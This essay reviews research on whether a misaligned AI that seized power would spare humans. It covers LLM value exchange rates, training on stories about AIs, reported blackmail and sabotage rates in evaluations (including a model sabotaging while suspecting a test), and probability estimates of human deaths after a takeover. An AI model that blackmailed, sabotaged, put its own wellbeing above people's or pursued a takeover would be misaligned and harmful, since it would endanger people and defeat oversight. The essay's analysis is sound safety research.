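An exchange rate is the number of lives in one group that the model values as much as a given number in another. GPT-4o valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some humans.

Under this logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in the number of people adds the same value. If the curve applied to everyone on Earth, an AI would gain as much by raising the number of survivors from 8,000 to 80,000 as from 800 million to 8 billion. It would have a strong reason to prevent extinction but little reason to save most people if sheltering a few took fewer resources. However, the curve was fitted to forced choices, which are weak evidence for how an AI would act at that scale.

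Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models tended to disfavour outcomes in which they gained power by force, and were more opposed than smaller ones to changes in their own values. This opposition to change would help preserve any care they had for humans, but it would also make any indifference harder to correct.

Later work casts doubt on whether these exchange rates are stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models similar questions both in isolation and as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The models' broad priorities stayed much the same, but the exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5, which would turn ten lives for one into four for one or 25 for one. Decisions about harm and self-preservation were among the most sensitive to context.

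*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Rankings fitted to some of a model's choices predicted about 94 per cent of its other choices, so the consistency Mazeika and colleagues found also appears in these models. But the paper reports a gap between what the models say they prefer and how they behave. A model could therefore rank human survival highly in a questionnaire and still do little to protect it.

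### Sharing with a powerless player

Economists use the dictator game to measure generosity towards someone with no leverage. One player divides a sum of money, and the other has to accept the split. Humans would be in much the same position as the second player after a takeover.

In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024), Mei, Xie and colleagues had two early versions of ChatGPT play this and other games. Where the chatbots differed from typical human players, they tended to be more generous and cooperative. Overall, they acted as if they were maximising the average of their own payoff and their partner's. In Mohseni's model, that would be an alignment of 0.5, far more than Christiano's argument requires.

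But a chatbot can't spend the money, so it gives up nothing by being generous. The result shows that ChatGPT had learned how a fair person plays. A better test would make the model give up something it was trained to pursue.

### Stories about AI in the training data

If models learn from fiction how an AI is supposed to treat people, different stories might change how they behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* on small models with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the text used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the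 other.

Each model then answered 4,174 questions, each with one good and one bad option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

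| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The improvement lasted after all the models received the same later training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents about well-behaved AIs only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining worked nearly as well. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining also ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. But when Tice and colleagues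 varied the stage at which they added such documents, some models stayed worse behaved after the later training.

Kutasov and colleagues found something similar in a much more capable model. Training it on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

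It therefore seems fairly easy to make a model behave better towards people, which supports Christiano's claim that training could produce some kindness. But Tice and colleagues' questions cover topics like deception and power-seeking, so the answers are better evidence about whether an AI would attempt a takeover than about whether it would spare people afterwards. Choosing the better of two written options is also much easier than acting well when something is at stake.

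The improvement was also easy to undo. It survived further training on harmless material, but Tice and colleagues report that it didn't prevent emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that all four versions, including the best-behaved one, showed emergent misalignment after narrow training on bad behaviour. Christiano accepts that an AI will stop being kind if its training makes kindness a serious liability for long enough. These experiments suggest that this may not take long. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, one pass through 5,400 examples was enough for the most susceptible models.

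### From current models to a superintelligence

Developers train all these chatbots to be kind, or at least to sound kind. Their good behaviour is therefore evidence about what such training achieves, but only weak evidence about what an AI would want without it. This evidence is still useful if developers train future AIs in the same way, but it doesn't show whether a model has learned to care about people or only to act as its developers want.

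Good results on a known test are especially hard to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios resembling the blackmail test lowered the blackmail rate without improving behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that had such training, never blackmailed anyone in the ordinary test. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate rose to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. In 12 of the 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the experiment anyway, so recognising a possible test doesn't always make a model behave better.

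None of these models could manage without humans, so they may behave well because they depend on people rather than because they care about them. Larger models' stated dislike of gaining power by force is reassuring only if it would persist when they had the opportunity to do so.

The AI that took over would also be unusual, because its training would have failed to stop it. We may therefore learn more about it from studies of models deliberately made misaligned than from studies of well-behaved ones. But researchers who study emergent misalignment choose how to cause it, and many of their methods reward deception or harmful advice. An AI that became misaligned because it pursued a harmless goal too strongly might treat people quite differently from the models in these studies.

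A more direct test would be to train a model to pursue a goal that has nothing to do with people, give it control of a simulated world that it believed was real, and vary how much of the goal it had to give up to keep people alive. Christiano's view would gain support if models kept people alive when this meant giving up a billionth of their goal, and continued to do so as they became larger and trained for longer. Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if models stopped keeping people alive, however little of the goal this required them to give up, or kept only altered people who were easier to please. If models gave up part of their goal to hurt people, it would be a mistake to expect even indifference from a misaligned superintelligence.

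## Estimates of how many people would survive a takeover

Any estimate of how many people a takeover would kill has to combine guessed inputs. Greenblatt made one in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research. He thinks that if misaligned AIs take over, human extinction is about 25 per cent likely, and he expects about half of the people now alive to die.

### Greenblatt's calculation

Most of the extinction risk in his estimate comes from AI industry making Earth uninhabitable. He thinks it is 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they care or because someone else rewards them for it. He thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that such a motive would be enough. Multiplying the two gives 68 per cent, which he rounds to 70.

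He then makes two small adjustments. First, he lowers the chance that the motive fails from 20 to 15 per cent, because there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the motive is large. This raises the 68 per cent to about 72. Second, he allows for the possibility that the AIs might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a high proportion of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

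Greenblatt doesn't explain how he divides the 25 per cent, but his other numbers suggest a split of 15 and 10 points. He says that AIs with full power and no motive to spare humans would eventually kill them all, and he gives a 15 per cent chance that there is no such motive. The other 10 points would then be cases where the AIs have a motive but it saves only some people.

He adds two other causes of death.

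| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths without extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 14% of people on average, counting extinction cases as zero |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 20% of people on average, on the same basis |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is slightly lower:

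$$1 - 0.85\times0.96\times0.95 \approx 0.22.$$

Greenblatt rounds to 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

$$0.25 + 0.75\times0.35 \approx 0.51.$$

He gives no derivation for the 35 per cent, but his inputs nearly reproduce it. They imply that, when humans avoid extinction, industrial expansion kills about 17 per cent of people on average, the takeover 21 per cent and hostile AIs about 3 per cent. If these causes are independent, 36 per cent of people die.

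### Which inputs matter most

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepts the structure of the argument but sees only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AIs would have even a small motive to spare humans. The commenter sees a 1 per cent chance that such a motive would come from preferences acquired in training, arguing that training good enough to make AIs really care about humans would probably have prevented the takeover.

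With that change, AIs have a motive to spare people, and that motive is enough, only 8 to 12 per cent of the time. If AIs without the motive kill everyone, extinction becomes 86 to 91 per cent likely, and the expected share of people killed is more than nine-tenths. If industrial expansion instead causes 15 extinctions for every 25 disasters, as in Greenblatt's totals, extinction is just under 60 per cent likely. The 86 to 91 per cent range fits better with what he says about AIs that have no motive to spare people.

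None of the other inputs affects the risk of extinction nearly as much. Doubling the 5 per cent for the takeover adds about four percentage points, and doubling the 4 per cent for hostile AIs adds about three. Expected deaths depend more on how violent the takeover is. Greenblatt expects it to kill about a quarter of people, counting the cases where it kills everyone. If he expected it to kill half, total expected deaths would rise from about 50 to 67 per cent.

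Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He ran out of time to discuss in detail why an AI might have a small motive to spare humans, the input that matters most. He also leaves out the possibility that our world is a simulation, which he calls a huge complication.

His earlier estimates show how easily such guesses change. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover kills more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that everyone dies if it does, which makes extinction about 33 per cent likely. Asked why the 50 per cent was so high, he said that after more thought he was closer to a third. In a later edit he lowered it to 20 per cent, with a 40 per cent chance that more than half of people die. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Redwood Research ones, because he defined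 death differently. In the comments, for example, he didn't count it as killing if an AI froze everyone's brain and revived them later.

### Christiano, Soares and Barnett

Christiano thinks a takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of causing billions of deaths. Greenblatt's similar figure is for the share of people who would die on average. If half of all people die on average, the chance that at least two billion die could be as low as one in three. The two estimates are therefore compatible, but they don't confirm each other. Christiano gave no figure for extinction.

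Soares gave no probability. His essay covers only an indifferent AI, though he said he considered indifference likely. He wasn't highly confident that humans would get nothing, since they might end up in an alien zoo. But every future he found plausible for humanity involved something he would squarely call death. He and Christiano both said they hadn't thought about the question much.

Barnett puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5 per cent. His figure assumes only that transformative AI, meaning AI with effects at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, arrives this century. It includes all the cases where no takeover happens. If extinction would always involve a takeover, the chance of extinction given a takeover is

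$$\frac{0.05}{P(\text{takeover})}.$$

Someone who thought a takeover was 20 per cent likely would get 25 per cent, the same as Greenblatt's figure. If they thought it was 50 per cent likely, they would get 10 per cent. Barnett's low number may therefore reflect optimism about avoiding a takeover as much as optimism about surviving one.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

In a 2026 LessWrong reply to Greenblatt, Levin argues that a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or everyone. Levin gives a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent of humanity, a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny number in something like a zoo, and an 8 per cent chance of an outcome in between.

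It seems unlikely that billions would die as a side effect of the AI's industry while the rest lived on, mainly because humans would fight back. People who learned that industry was about to boil the oceans would resist desperately, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For some to survive, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly, and it would have to care enough to avoid killing people during the takeover but too little to stop its industry from killing them afterwards.

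Levin adds that societies limit damage until their defences break. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it is defeated. Levin draws a loose analogy with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. Levin also expects some rogue AIs to be irrational, and thinks one might try to kill everyone even if doing so left it much worse off.

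The argument about resistance is strong for an AI that could still lose, but weaker for one that is already secure. The deaths from industrial expansion that Greenblatt describes happen when AIs already hold effectively all power, so resistance might come too late to provoke anything.

The air-crash analogy is weaker still. Passengers all hit the ground together, but humans are spread across the world, so the number who survive a disaster can vary widely. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's population. An AI that used a pandemic to break human resistance could stop once the resistance had collapsed.

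Levin says these odds imply that about 89 per cent of people die in expectation if there is a takeover. The calculation isn't shown, but the number follows if half of humanity dies on average in the middle cases and only the cases with more than 1 per cent dead count as takeovers:

$$\frac{0.29 + 0.5\times0.08}{0.29+0.08} \approx 0.89.$$

This leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody, although Greenblatt's definition doesn't require a takeover to kill anyone. If 20 of Levin's 63 points were such takeovers, the figure would fall to 58 per cent. If 29 were, it would fall to 50 per cent, the same as Greenblatt's. Much of the apparent gap between them could therefore come from what each counts as a takeover.

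### What counts as survival

Estimates of how many people would survive a takeover differ partly in what they count as surviving, though disagreements about AI risk aren't usually about definitions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the premises behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about present facts. The dispute over whether an AI would have a small motive to spare humans is also about forecasts and causes.

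*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small poll from December 2025, shows how much the definition of doom can matter. It asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for the mildest outcome they would still call doom if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what humans can. About 80 per cent of the 21 who answered didn't count disempowerment as doom. The median estimates were 15 per cent for mass loss of life and 15 per cent for disempowerment without it, though only 12 people answered the question about mass deaths. One person gave 15 and 60 per cent, so their estimate of doom would be 15 or 75 per cent, depending on whether it included disempowerment.

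*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) defines survival differently. It counts humanity as not surviving if it goes extinct, if its population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices about their own lives. Humanity does survive, on this definition, if AIs hold political control but leave people a good deal of personal freedom. It would therefore count as surviving if an AI left Earth alone and people lived comfortably there, but not if the AI kept them in cages.

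| Estimate | What it assumes | How it treats unusual outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: 25% extinction, 50% of people die | Misaligned AIs take over | Uploads count as alive if the person is content with it on reflection. Drastic change without consent counts as death, and captivity doesn't. |
| Christiano: about 50% chance of billions of deaths | An AI takeover | Not specified |
| Soares: no figure | An AI indifferent to humans | An improved copy of humanity doesn't count as survival |
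| Barnett: about 5% extinction | Transformative AI this century | Not specified |
| Levin: 29% extinction or nearly so | Superintelligence | A tiny captive population is grouped with extinction |

Estimates also depend on the period they cover. Greenblatt counts only extinction within 300 years of a takeover, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. If an AI spares humans at first but has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of killing them all, the chance that it has done so is 26 per cent after 300 years and 95 per cent after 3,000. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say that even nation-states pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophes over thousands of years, and that humans may be unable to deter AIs vastly more powerful than themselves.

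### Where surviving a takeover fits

Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity might survive AI, which they call survival stories. In "technical plateau", the science proves too hard for anyone to build an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. In "cultural plateau", humanity bans research into such AI. The other two stories apply if extremely powerful AIs appear. In "alignment", the AIs' goals prevent them from destroying humanity. In "oversight", people can reliably detect and disable any AI that would.

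AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. The probability of that is the product of four chances, each being the chance that one fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance were one half, the result would be one in 16.

If superintelligent AIs take over, plateaus and oversight have both failed, which leaves only alignment. Cappelen and colleagues define alignment broadly enough to include an AI that seizes power but spares everyone because it cares about them slightly, even though its developers would say that alignment had failed. An AI that spares humans in exchange for payment presumably counts as aligned too, since it does so to serve its own goals, but it might stop sparing them once the payments ended.

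This definition is so broad that it is easy to double-count the chance that an AI takes over but spares people. Suppose someone uses "alignment" in the developers' sense and estimates a one in 16 chance that all four failures occur. They can then multiply by Greenblatt's 25 per cent to get a one in 64 chance of extinction. But if their estimate for alignment already includes AIs that take over and spare people, the one in 16 needs no further reduction.

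Their main argument against the alignment story is that AIs' goals are likely to conflict with ours, because resources are scarce and humans plan to control AIs. That is a good reason to expect conflict before a takeover, but a weaker reason to expect it afterwards, when the AI is free of human control and would need only a tiny share of its resources to keep people alive.

### Whether the number should change anything

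Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about these estimates should change what most people do. He thinks humans would lose control of the future whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 per cent of people in expectation, and whether extinction is 10 or 90 per cent likely. Christiano likewise finds a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of billions of deaths unacceptable, and he cares a lot about building a flourishing civilisation as well as about staying alive.

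The poll asked what chance of doom would make it unacceptable to develop AGI. The median answer was 1 per cent, though only five to seven people responded. If a takeover has a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, the risk passes that limit once a takeover is more than 4 per cent likely. If the chance of extinction is 90 per cent, the risk passes the limit once a takeover is more than about 1.1 per cent likely. Anyone who accepts the limit and puts the chance of a takeover above 4 per cent would therefore conclude, with either figure, that building such an AI is unacceptable.

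Some narrower decisions depend on what would cause the deaths. Greenblatt notes that measures that can't prevent a takeover in the long run could still reduce deaths before then, including deaths from failed attempts. Defences against engineered pandemics might do this. They would be worth much less if nearly all the deaths came after a takeover, from an AI that had no reason to keep anyone alive.

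Shulman said that Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that everyone would almost certainly be killed, and that many people took Soares to be saying the same. If the claim was false, he argued, it could frighten people who care more about their own lives than about distant galaxies into supporting a cause for the wrong reason. He compared it to climate activists claiming that missing the latest emissions target would soon kill everyone. He also thought that Soares should check the claim with special care because it was so useful for persuading people.

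Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He agreed that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he means that it will be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He also argued that the chance of an exotic afterlife, such as aliens restoring people from scans, shouldn't stop him from warning people that AI could kill them. He pointed out that most people believe in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it. He doubted that people who thought it through would care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their families.

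Soares's defence works if an AI scans people and sells the scans to aliens, since most people would call that dying. It doesn't answer Shulman's objection about people who stay alive on Earth or in a shelter, an outcome that Greenblatt and Christiano both consider fairly likely. Greenblatt's figures would justify telling people that a takeover has about a one in two chance of killing them, but not that it almost certainly will.
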